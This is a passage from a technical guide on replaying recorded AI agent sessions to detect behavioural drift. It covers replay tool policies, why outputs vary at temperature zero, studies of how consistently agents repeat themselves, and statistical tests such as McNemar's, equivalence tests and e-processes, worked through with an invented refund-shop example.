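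Kitaru, an open-source tool from ZenML, handles divergence differently because it replays a different part of the run. According to ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, Kitaru reruns the whole agent from the start, including the model, and a *tool policy* determines how the replay answers each tool call. In the trade example, Kitaru would show whether the agent still orders 1,000 shares, while Chronicle shows whether the tool would stop that order.

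ZenML's *Mastra*, a guide to using Kitaru with the Mastra agent framework, describes three working policies. "History" returns a recorded result, "static" returns a value the user chose in advance, and "passthrough" calls the real tool. ZenML's *Guides* also lists responses generated by a language model.

The history policy looks for a recorded call with the same tool name and arguments. This is stricter than Chronicle's count, and it can reject a call that means the same thing as the recorded one. If the payment tool takes a written reason and the agent now writes "coat arrived torn" instead of "torn coat", the replay finds no match, and the user chooses what happens next.

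| Response to a missing record | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The replay stops | The case gives no final decision |
| Return an error | The agent sees a failed tool call and carries on | The agent may react to a failure that would not have happened |
| Call the live tool | The real tool runs | Real side effects, and today's facts mixed with March's |

Stopping is the safest of the three. ZenML's *Pydantic AI*, a guide for another framework, presents it as the guarantee that no unrecorded call reaches a live system. But the stopped cases can distort the count of flips. Suppose a shop replays 50 refunds, and 38 finish, 2 of them with flips, while 12 stop at an unrecorded call. Reporting 2 flips in 38 (5%) leaves out the 12 cases where the agent did something new. The true number is between 2 and 14 out of 50, or 4% to 28%.

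Returning an error lets more cases finish, but it can also cause flips. If the history check fails, the agent may pass the customer to a person, when the real tool would have returned a clean history and the agent would have paid. The shop would then see an escalation caused by the missing record.

Searching more recordings for a match reduces misses, but the match may not reflect the data as it stood in the original session. Kitaru can answer a call with a recorded result from any session in the test set, and it then uses the newest completed match, according to ZenML's *Vercel AI SDK*. If a later session looked up the same coat order after the refund, a replay of the March case would receive "refunded" instead of "delivered", just as a live rerun would.

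For the payment, a static answer often works better than searching the record for a match. If the new agent offers $150 instead of $180, the record can't contain a matching payment, and a replay that stops there won't get past the change the shop wanted to find. A static answer of "payment accepted" lets the agent finish without moving money, and the shop can compare the two amounts afterwards.

### Keeping a replay from acting twice

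ZenML's *Introducing the new Kitaru* says teams often can't replay sessions against live tools because doing so could repeat refunds, emails and changes to customer records. Yet if the user sets no policy, Kitaru passes calls to the live tools. ZenML warns that a replayed payment call then "refunds the card again".

The history policy is still dangerous if it is set to call the live tool when a record is missing. Before saving, the Mastra connector shortens long texts and removes fields with names such as "token" or "password", then marks the affected calls as incomplete. Kitaru treats an incomplete record as a missing one, so a payment call with a "token" field could be in the log and still go to the live payment system during the replay. For any tool that changes something, "fail" or a static answer is safer.

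Chronicle's tests carry a similar risk, because the tool under test has to run. If the guard is missing and the order tool has access to the real broker, the test will sell another $190,000 of stock before it reports the failure. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, a separate environment where actions have no outside effect. For example, the agent's refund and replacement tools in ZenML's *Complete returns agent tutorial* change only a temporary store in the computer's memory.

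Neither tool can undo an outside action if a later step of the replay fails. ZenML suggests *idempotency keys*, identifiers that let a payment system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. They help only if the replay sends the original key, because the system treats a request with a new key as a new payment.

### What these tests can detect

ZenML advises users to replay the recorded session unchanged before testing a modification, and CapFence recommends the same control for rules. A single matching replay of an agent is weak evidence, because the next run may still come out differently.

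ZenML's *Build a regression suite from production* extends the method from one case to a fixed set, such as 50 refund sessions, that runs against each proposed change. Small programs called *evaluators* give each session a verdict. ZenML recommends comparing an evaluator's verdicts with those human experts have already given on the same sessions before letting it block a release.

Such a set is good at detecting the return of a known failure, but only in the steps that run live. The Chronicle test will fail if someone removes the trade guard, but it will keep passing if a new model confuses dollars with shares ten times as often, because the test takes the model's order from the record. A Kitaru replay runs the new model, so it can reveal that change if repeated enough times.

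Gradual drift can pass every test in the set. Suppose the shop's evaluator checks that no refund exceeds $200, and the agent's average refund on the same 50 cases rises from $120 to $150 over a year. Every session still passes. To see the rise, the shop has to compare each new amount with the recorded one instead of with the limit.

Unforeseen failures are harder to turn into tests, because somebody has to notice the first one. ZenML advises adding each new failure to the set, and notes that the evaluator must be able to recognise it. An evaluator that checks only that the agent issued a refund will pass a session in which the money went to the wrong customer.

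## How much an unchanged agent disagrees with itself

An agent's noise floor, its rate of flips when nothing has changed, depends on the model, the task, and how closely the team compares the runs.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *Temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. If "approve" has a 60% chance and "refuse" 40% at temperature 1, "approve" rises to 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

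The output can still vary because the scores vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 twice would give 1,230, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the varying order of addition to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the programs on its graphics processor (GPU) add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same refund request can get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. Many engineers assumed that the order varies because the parts of a GPU finish at unpredictable times, but when the lab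 multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical.

These differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a long answer offers many chances for that. The lab asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

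Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server handling other requests. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first differing token, most pairs had almost no matching stretch. This may only change the wording of a chat answer, but in an agent's run the changed token may be part of a tool's name or a search term, and the tool's reply then affects every later step.

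### Settings and tools

A temperature of zero may also never reach the model. Agno, a framework for building agents, had a fault in its connection to Claude models that treated zero as "not set", so requests ran at a default near 1.0 (*Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output*, 2026). Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, gives the default as exactly 1.0 and adds that even zero doesn't make results fully deterministic. Some newer models don't offer the setting at all. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, says Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related settings.

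Some providers accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws. Cohere says that repeating a request with the same seed produces the same tokens, but that updates to the model may invalidate it. A seed is therefore more reliable for repeats on the same day than for a comparison between March and October.

Tools that read live data, such as stock prices or search results, add further variation. A refund issued in one trial also changes what the next trial finds, so Khatchadourian recommends resetting the simulated state between trials. A team should measure its noise floor with the same tools, live or frozen, as the replay it wants to interpret.

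### What reproducible inference costs

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the GPU programs to be *batch-invariant*, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The rewritten programs are slower because they can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a program that serves models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the slowdown on much larger models.

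| Source | What it measured | Cost of reproducible output |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers from a small model | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS | SGLang, on average | 34% slower |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang with a small model, eight workloads | 24% to 36% less output per second |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three large models | Up to 74% less output per second |

Requiring reproducible output for one request can slow down the others running with it. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests running, but only 415 when one of the 11 required reproducible output. Their system avoids this by generating text at full speed and then rechecking it in batches of a fixed size. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. Requests that don't need reproducible output skip the check.

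In a replay set, however, every request needs it. In that case, Gond and colleagues found rechecking faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode in all but one workload, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant programs. Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt alone and pad every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. This produced 15% to 324% more output per second than batch-invariant programs. It works best when many requests run at once, as they would in a large replay, and wastes computation when there are few.

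Their guarantee holds only while the hardware, software version, number format and division of the model across GPUs stay the same. Repeating a March run exactly in October would require all of these to have stayed fixed, which a team using a hosted model can't ensure itself.

Reproducible inference doesn't remove near-ties either. If an agent's scores for "approve" and "refuse" are almost equal, a harmless new sentence in the prompt may reverse their order. The new version would then refuse on every run, and the shop could mistake a small shift in the scores for a firm change in judgement.

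### Comparing runs at five levels

Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents*, an IBM study first released in January 2026 and since revised, measured how consistently unchanged agents handle the same case. It used two tasks with 50 invented cases each. In compliance triage, the agent dismisses, investigates or escalates an alert about a transaction. In data operations, it repairs, escalates or quarantines a faulty record. The study covered 2,957 runs across 12 configurations, each pairing one model with one task. Models on local computers ran each case eight times, and hosted models ran each case three times.

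The results depend on what has to match for two runs to count as the same. Applied to the refund agent, the study's five levels look like this:

| Level | What has to match | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final label | One run approves and the other refuses |
| Tool set | Which tools the agent called | Only one run checks the customer's history |
| Tool order | The calls' names, order and repetitions | One run looks up the order twice |
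| Arguments | The input to each call as well | The runs look up different orders |
| Results | The value each call returned as well | The same lookup returns "delivered", then "refunded" |

Two runs with the same tool order must have the same tool set, but the reverse isn't true. An agent can also make the same calls and still reach a different decision.

Khatchadourian reports *case unanimity*, the share of cases in which every trial matched:

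U = (number of cases in which all k trials match) ÷ (number of cases)

These are some of the results, all for configurations that covered the full 50 cases:

| Model and task | Trials per case (k) | Decision | Tool set | Tool order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data operations | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, compliance | 3 | 68% | 88% | 66% |
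| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sonnet 4 repeated its decision far more often than the sequence of tool calls that led to it. On compliance cases, only the order or number of calls varied. On data operations, the tools themselves also varied in 44% of cases. On three compliance cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time but changed its decision.

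Sonnet 4's three runs on case DQ-001, the trade with the negative price, all ended in quarantine, but the agent called for a human in only one. It also gathered evidence differently across the runs. In the first, it searched earlier fixes twice before checking the reference data, while in the other two it checked the reference data first and then searched earlier fixes three times. The log doesn't show whether the escalation went through. It also doesn't show whether the case needed one, which someone would have to judge from the task's rules.

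### From unanimity to a noise floor

Unanimity falls as the number of trials rises, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent gives one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, independently on each run. All k trials match with probability 0.9^k + 0.1^k:

- Two trials: 82%
- Three trials: 73%
- Five trials: 59%
- Eight trials: 43%

The table above understates how consistent GPT-OSS is compared with Sonnet 4, because GPT-OSS was run eight times on each case and Sonnet 4 three times, and more runs make a disagreement more likely.

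A replay usually compares one old run with one new run, so the relevant noise floor is the chance that two runs disagree. For the agent above it is 18%, the complement of the two-trial figure. Sonnet 4's unanimity of 84% doesn't give the floor directly, but a second measure of the same runs does. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, a later study, reports the average share of trials that gave each case's most common result. For Sonnet 4's data-operations decisions, this is 94.7%. The two figures fit together only if 42 cases were unanimous and eight split two to one:

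(42 × 1 + 8 × 2/3) ÷ 50 = 94.7%

In a case that splits two to one, two runs picked at random disagree two times in three. The noise floor is therefore 8/50 × 2/3, or 10.7%. Rerunning this unchanged agent once on the 50 cases should produce about five flips. For tool order, 13 cases are unanimous, 25 split two to one and 12 have three different orders, so the floor is 57%.

Even these figures are uncertain, because they include default labels that the study's software filled in when it couldn't read an answer ("investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data operations). Khatchadourian also found that "quarantine" was Sonnet 4's most common decision on 49 of the 50 data-operations cases. Even if the model produced all of those labels itself, an agent that gives nearly every case the same label will easily agree with itself, whether or not it has examined the case.

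The logs didn't reliably keep the arguments and results of tool calls either. In cases where the decision changed, the software rewrote the logs and left the lists of tool results empty, so the evidence was missing where it would have been most useful. The study could therefore measure only the first three levels.

### Newer models and fuller records

*DFAH-Bench* filled this gap in July 2026 with new runs of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model ran the 100 cases three times, with frozen tool data and software that kept arguments and results. *DFAH-Bench* marked unreadable answers as invalid instead of giving them a label. The table shows the average share of trials that matched each case's most common result. These shares aren't comparable with the unanimity rates above, so the table also includes the older Sonnet 4 runs on the same measure.

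| Model | Decision | Tool order | Order, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (older runs) | 94.3% | 73.3% | Not available |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |

The newer Sonnet was no more repeatable than the older one, although differences in software and settings rule out a strict comparison. Khatchadourian excluded ten of the 200 groups of three runs because one run in each lacked a valid record. If those runs were unusual in other ways, the true agreement may be somewhat lower.

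Comparing arguments reveals real differences but also counts trivial ones. In case DQ-003, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order three times and escalated each time. In the first run, it searched for earlier fixes with a different term and found nothing. In the other two, it found an entry describing 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. That changed the evidence the agent saw. But the agent also worded its reason for escalating differently each time, and an exact comparison counts both kinds of difference equally. A team that compares free-text fields will get a high noise floor that could hide the differences it cares about.

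The floor can be low. Khatchadourian ran two small local models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, eight times each on a task that required the same four lookups in every case. Within every usable group, the runs matched exactly, including arguments and results. The fixed workflow left the models little to vary, so this doesn't show that they would be as steady on the other tasks. It still seems worth measuring the floor separately for each kind of case, since a shop's routine refunds may be far more stable than its disputed ones.

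### When agreement misleads

A high average can hide an important exception. In the older runs, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.6% for both decisions and tool order. But in one data-operations case, all eight runs ended with the label "auto-fix", and in one of them the agent never called the tool that applies the fix. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be an approval without a payment. In another case, the agent made the same calls all eight times but chose "quarantine" seven times and "auto-fix" once. The first exception lowered only the tool-order score and the second lowered only the decision score, so the two averages came out equal.

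An agent can also make the same mistake on every run. In a separate test, the task's rule required escalation for any difference of 1,000 cents or more. Given a difference of 2,000 cents, a small model, Granite 4.1, chose "investigate" in all three runs, so its noise floor on that case was zero even though every answer was wrong.

Faulty logging can produce the same perfect score. Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs that agreed completely and deleted the first tool call from each, then all the calls. Agreement stayed at 100% both times because every record had the same deletion. Checking for required tools caught the deletions in only 24 of the 48 records, since the other runs had made only optional calls. Comparing each record with a second log, written as each tool finished, caught all 48. A team that measures a noise floor of zero should make that comparison before trusting the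 result.

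## Testing whether flips mean drift: a refund agent in numbers

Suppose the refund shop takes 2,000 cases that the old version of its agent decided and replays each once through the current version, with the old rules and snapshots in place. All the shop's numbers in this section are invented.

| | New version approves | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version approved** | 1,430 | 70 |
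| **Old version refused** | 110 | 390 |

In total, 180 decisions (9%) flip, and the approval rate rises from 75% to 77%. When the shop replays each version against itself, the old version flips on 6% of cases and the new one on 5%. These noise floors are lower than the 10.7% calculated earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Testing for a shift in the approval rate

McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, compares two yes-or-no results for the same cases. It uses only the flips. If both versions are equally likely to approve each case, random variation produces flips in both directions at the same rate, so a lopsided split is evidence of a real shift:

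(110 − 70)² ÷ (110 + 70) = 1,600 ÷ 180 = 8.9

This gives a p-value of about 0.003, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in 1,000. The formula is an approximation, so with fewer than about 25 flips it is safer to calculate the exact probability, treating the flips as a series of coin tosses.

Comparing the versions on the same cases saves a lot of work. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that McNemar's test typically needed less than half as many test items as a formula for separate samples. The number of cases still grows quickly as the shift gets smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the 5% level, the shop needs roughly

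7.85 × (share of flips) ÷ (shift)²

If 9% of decisions flip, detecting a 2-point shift requires about 1,800 cases, and detecting a 1-point shift requires about 7,100. If a steadier agent flipped on only 4% of cases, 800 would be enough to detect the 2-point shift.

Running a few scenarios repeatedly is also expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run of a complex agent, testing 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. To estimate the approval rate across all its traffic, the shop learns more from running many different cases once each than from running a few cases many times.

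McNemar's test detects only a net shift, however. If 90 decisions had flipped each way, the test statistic would be (90 − 90)² ÷ 180 = 0, even though 9% of customers would have received a different answer. An overall score can hide disagreement in the same way. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) calls the expected disagreement between two models *churn* and shows that their accuracy doesn't determine it. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of cases can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of them.

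Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found changes in both directions when small open models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but 11.0% of the questions showed a "reliable" improvement and 10.3% a "reliable" decline. These counts probably include some noise, because a difference of two correct answers in ten was enough to qualify. If both models had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, they would differ by at least that much about half the time. But half of the questions that qualified changed by at least five correct answers in ten.

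### Subtracting the noise

To measure change in both directions, the shop can subtract the disagreement that comes from random variation. Let p be the old version's probability of approving a particular case, and q the new version's. If the runs are independent, the probabilities of disagreement are:

- Old version against new: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq
- Old version against itself: 2p(1 − p)
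- New version against itself: 2q(1 − q)

Half the sum of the last two is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from the first line leaves

p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

The result is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Averaged over the shop's cases, it is

9% − (6% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 3.5%

This corrected difference is the average *squared* change in the probability of approval, so it isn't the share of cases that changed. Several patterns would produce the same 3.5%:

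| Cases that changed | Change in each case's approval probability |
|---|---|
| 70 (3.5%) | From 0% to 100%, or the reverse |
| 280 (14%) | 50 points |
| 2,000 (100%) | About 19 points |

Because a squared change can't exceed 1, at least 3.5% of the cases must have changed. If they had all moved towards approval, the approval rate would have risen by at least 3.5 points. It rose by only 2 points, so unless sampling error explains the gap, some cases must have moved towards refusal.

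Comparing the 9% with the old version's 6% alone can miss a change when the new version is more consistent than the old one. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) used a similar comparison, expecting two versions of a model to differ at least as much as two retrains of the same model. Suppose the old agent approved a borderline refund 60% of the time and the new one always approves it. The old agent disagrees with itself 48% of the time but with the new one only 40% of the time, so the flip rate is below the old agent's noise level. The full correction still detects the change: 40% − (48% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 16%, which is the square of the 0.4 difference in approval rates.

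The shop can also test whether the 3.5% is due to chance. It runs each version twice on every case and pairs each old run with one of the new runs. If nothing has changed, then in cases where both pairs flip, the flips are as likely to go in opposite directions as in the same direction. Suppose they go in the same direction in 80 cases and in opposite directions in 10. The excess of 70 cases is 3.5% of 2,000, which matches the corrected difference. McNemar's formula gives (80 − 10)² ÷ 90 = 54, far more than chance would explain.

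The same subtraction works when the agent has more than two options, such as approving, refusing or escalating. The result is half the sum of the squared changes in the options' probabilities.

### If the old version is gone

To measure the old version's 6%, the shop needs at least two decisions from the old version on each case. If it logged only one per case and then retired that version, it can't measure the 6%.

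It can still detect that something has changed. If the two versions behaved identically, the new version would disagree with the log about as often as it disagrees with itself, which is 5% of the time, but it disagrees with the log 9% of the time. The size of the change, however, is very uncertain. If the old version never disagreed with itself, the corrected difference is 9% − 2.5% = 6.5%. If it disagreed with itself on 12% of cases, the difference is only 0.5%.

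The shop also can't tell whether a particular refusal in March was the old agent's usual answer or a rare exception. It can avoid both problems by replaying the test set through the old version once or twice before retiring it, and storing the results.

### Uncertainty and rare events

These calculations assume that the 2,000 decisions are independent. If they are, the 90% confidence interval for the rise in the approval rate is 0.9 to 3.1 points, and the corrected difference is roughly 2.3% to 4.7%.

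Decisions from the same session often aren't independent. Suppose the shop's decisions came from 400 sessions of five requests each, and all five flipped whenever one did. The 180 flips would come from only 36 sessions, with 22 moving towards approval and 14 towards refusal. McNemar's formula would then give (22 − 14)² ÷ 36 = 1.8 and a p-value of 0.18, so the evidence for a shift would be weak.

To allow for this, the shop can resample whole sessions:

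1. Draw 400 sessions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the decisions from each drawn session, together with their replays.
3. Recalculate the approval shift and the corrected difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also advises keeping paired results together when resampling. Resampling old and new decisions separately would lose the benefit of comparing the same cases.

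Resampling can't give a useful upper limit on the rate of an event that never appears in the replay. Suppose the agent never pays a refund to the wrong customer in 2,000 replayed decisions. If the true rate of such payments is r, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit for r of about 3/n, which is 0.15% for 2,000 cases. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 requests a year would make about 150 wrong payments. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same 5% level takes about 30,000 cases without a wrong payment.

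The limit is much weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the cases involve refunds above $150 and none has an error, the error rate for such refunds could still be as high as 5%. Running each of those cases ten times would show more about them, but the sample would still contain only 60 different cases.

### Showing that a change is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that an agent is stable. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that McNemar's test is designed to detect a difference, and with too few cases it will detect none. Showing stability requires an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

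The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out a fall as large. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose the shop will accept a shift of up to 3 points either way:

| Flips to refusal and to approval | McNemar p-value | 90% interval for the shift | Within 3 points? |
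|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 110, in 2,000 cases | 0.003 | +0.9 to +3.1 points | Not shown |
| 90 and 90, in 2,000 cases | 1.0 | −1.1 to +1.1 points | Yes |
| 4 and 5, in 100 cases | 1.0 | −3.9 to +5.9 points | Not shown |

The last two rows have the same p-value, but only the larger replay supports a claim of stability. The claim applies only to the approval rate, because 9% of individual decisions still flipped. The shop needs a separate margin for the corrected difference.

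With a margin of 5 points, the first row would pass the equivalence test even though McNemar's test shows a significant shift. Both results can hold because the approval rate has changed, but by less than the shop cares about.

The shop therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points, explained why a smaller difference wouldn't matter in practice, and repeated the test at 3 and 7 points. If the shop claimed "equivalence within 3.1 points" after looking at the first row, it would be fitting the margin to the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as limits on how large the effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence.

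### Testing every week

If the shop tests at the 5% level every week, false alarms accumulate. Over 52 independent tests of an unchanged agent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52 = 93%. Tests that reuse the same cases aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests. Each week's p-value would then have to fall below 0.001, and the shop's result of 0.003 would no longer be significant. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes this kind of correction as too conservative because it ignores the dependence between the tests. The paper instead uses sequential methods, which accumulate evidence over time.

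One such method works like a series of bets. The shop keeps two scores, both starting at 1. The first is a bet on a shift towards approval, so each flip to approval multiplies it by 1.2 and each flip to refusal multiplies it by 0.8. The second is a bet on a shift towards refusal, so the multipliers are swapped. After each flip, the shop averages the two scores and raises an alarm if the average reaches 20.

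If flips are equally likely in both directions, the expected multiplier is (1.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1, so neither score is expected to grow. Statisticians call such a running score an *e-process*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that, when nothing has changed, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With an alarm at 20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the shop checks.

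For the shop's 180 flips, the first score ends at 1.2^110 × 0.8^70, or about 84, and the second is almost zero. Their average is 42, which is high enough to trigger an alarm. With more cautious multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, the average would be only 11. The shop can adjust the multipliers as it goes, but each adjustment may depend only on earlier flips.

The bets are fair only under certain conditions:

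- Each flip has to come from a case the shop hasn't used before. If the old agent's logged decision was a rare refusal of a refund it usually approved, the case would flip to approval almost every week, even if nothing had changed.
- Decisions in the same session may be related, so the shop should place one bet per session, based on the direction in which most of its flips went. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) similarly bets on whole episodes when the results within them are dependent.

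The shop may choose new cases based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes so that an auditor can follow up a suspicious pattern without invalidating the test.

This flexibility can delay or prevent the detection of a real difference. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) reanalysed a trial in which 7% of patients died in one group and 1% in another, with 100 patients in each. The score reached about 15 and never crossed the threshold, although the original analysis had put the probability of a real difference at about 98%. If the refund shop replays 200 cases a week and the flips split as in the example, the average takes about eight weeks to reach 20.

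A long stable period makes detection even slower, because the scores gradually shrink when flips are balanced. After half a year without drift, both would typically be below 0.001 and need months to recover. The shop can restart the scores each quarter and raise the alarm threshold to 80, which limits the risk of a false alarm to at most 1.25% per quarter, or 5% per year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay for language-model monitoring in general.

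Like McNemar's test, these bets detect only a net shift. To look for changes in both directions, the shop can run both versions twice on each new case and, when both pairs of runs flip, bet on whether the two flips go in the same direction.

### When another model grades the decisions

The shop can read most refund decisions directly from the payment call. But it may need a second language model, a *grader*, to answer questions about an agent's written reply, such as whether it promised the customer a refund. The grader's mistakes can look like drift.

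Suppose the grader misreads 5% of replies at random. When it reads an old reply and a new one, it misreads exactly one of them 9.5% of the time. If no decisions had changed, the shop would still measure a flip rate of 9.5%. With a true flip rate of 9%, it would measure 16.8%.

The noise correction removes much of this error, because the grader also makes each version appear less consistent with itself. The corrected difference falls from 3.5% to 2.8%, however, so the shop would underestimate the change. To find the true flip rate, it can ask people to read a sample of the replies:

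| Grader's result | Cases | Sample read by people | Real flips in the sample | Estimated real flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 336 | 200 | 97 | 163 |
| No flip | 1,664 | 300 | 3 | 17 |

The estimated total is 180, or 9% of the 2,000 cases. The sample has to include cases the grader marked as unchanged. Otherwise, people could remove the false flips but would never find the real flips the grader missed.

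Human labels can also correct a measured approval rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two properties of the grader. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real approvals that it labels as approvals, and its *specificity* is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. The corrected rate is

(measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

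The correction can fail when the grader's error rates differ between versions. Suppose both agents approve 75% of requests, but the new one words its refusals so gently that the grader mistakes 10% of them for approvals. The grader misreads only 2% of the old agent's refusals, and it recognises every approval from both agents. The measured approval rates are 75.5% for the old agent and 77.5% for the new one, a false rise of 2 points. Correcting each version with its own specificity brings both rates back to 75%. If the shop uses the old version's labels to correct both, the false rise remains.

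Fiedler found a more serious failure when comparing Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw scores from two graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting both models with shared labels widened the error to 33.0 and 21.8 points in Qwen's favour. A different method with separate labels for each model got the direction right but exaggerated Gemma's lead to about 14 points. The graders were barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so more elaborate statistics could not fully fix the comparison.

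Detecting a small shift also takes many human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a confidence interval less than 10 points wide took about 200. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so an interval 2 points wide would take about 5,000. To detect a 2-point shift, the shop is better off reading decisions from tool calls wherever it can.

The grader also has to stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of models that score essays and found that all five updates it examined changed how severely the models graded. The shop should grade old and new replies with the same grader version, instead of comparing today's scores with those stored in March. It can also regrade a few fixed replies every day to check the grader. In the essay study, such checks revealed within hours that a provider had withdrawn one of the graders.

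### From flips to a decision

The shop starts with a random sample of its traffic and adds cases where mistakes would be costly, such as large refunds and past disputes. It has to correct for these additions when it estimates overall rates. If large refunds make up 3% of traffic but 15% of the replay set, they should count for only 3% of the estimate. Replaying only the cases where the old model seemed unsure is risky, because confidence may not show which answers will change for the worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined confidence and several other signals and found none that consistently predicts which correct answers an update will break.

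Next, the shop weights flips by the harm they could cause. Suppose the 110 newly approved refunds average $60 and the 70 newly refused ones average $150. The agent now approves 40 more refunds but pays out $3,900 less in total, so it looks more generous by count but stricter by payout. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a poorly chosen measure may have almost no chance of detecting a shift, so it makes sense to track both. Neither measure shows whether the new decisions are better, which depends on what happens after them.

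The shop also sets its limits before running the replay. Bhardwaj recommends three possible verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive), so that a lack of evidence doesn't count as a pass. With limits like these, the shop's results would be:

| Measure | Limit set beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in approval rate | Less than 3 points either way | +0.9 to +3.1 points | Inconclusive |
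| Corrected difference | Below 2% | 2.3% to 4.7% | Fail |
| Refunds to the wrong customer | Below 0.1% | None in 2,000, so up to 0.15% | Inconclusive |

For the last measure, 1,000 more cases without a wrong payment would be enough to pass. The shop should decide in advance how many cases to add, or use a sequential test. Adding cases until an ordinary test gives the answer the shop wants creates the same problem as weekly testing. Checking many kinds of refund separately also produces false alarms, about one for every 20 tests at the 5% level.

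A failed limit is a reason to inspect the flips, starting with the most harmful. The shop should run each flipped case about ten more times with both versions. In Cacioli's study, 25% of the changes found by a single run appeared to be noise after ten runs. The single run also missed 42% of the changes that the ten runs found, so some cases that didn't flip are worth rerunning too. The shop should leave the original runs out of the new count. It used those runs to pick the flipped cases, so including them would exaggerate the change.

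Some cases will be unstable under both versions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests accepting a test that passes 85% to 95% of the time but redesigning one that passes 40% to 60% of the time. If the agent approves the same refund about half the time, the shop may need a clearer instruction for such cases more than a better drift test.

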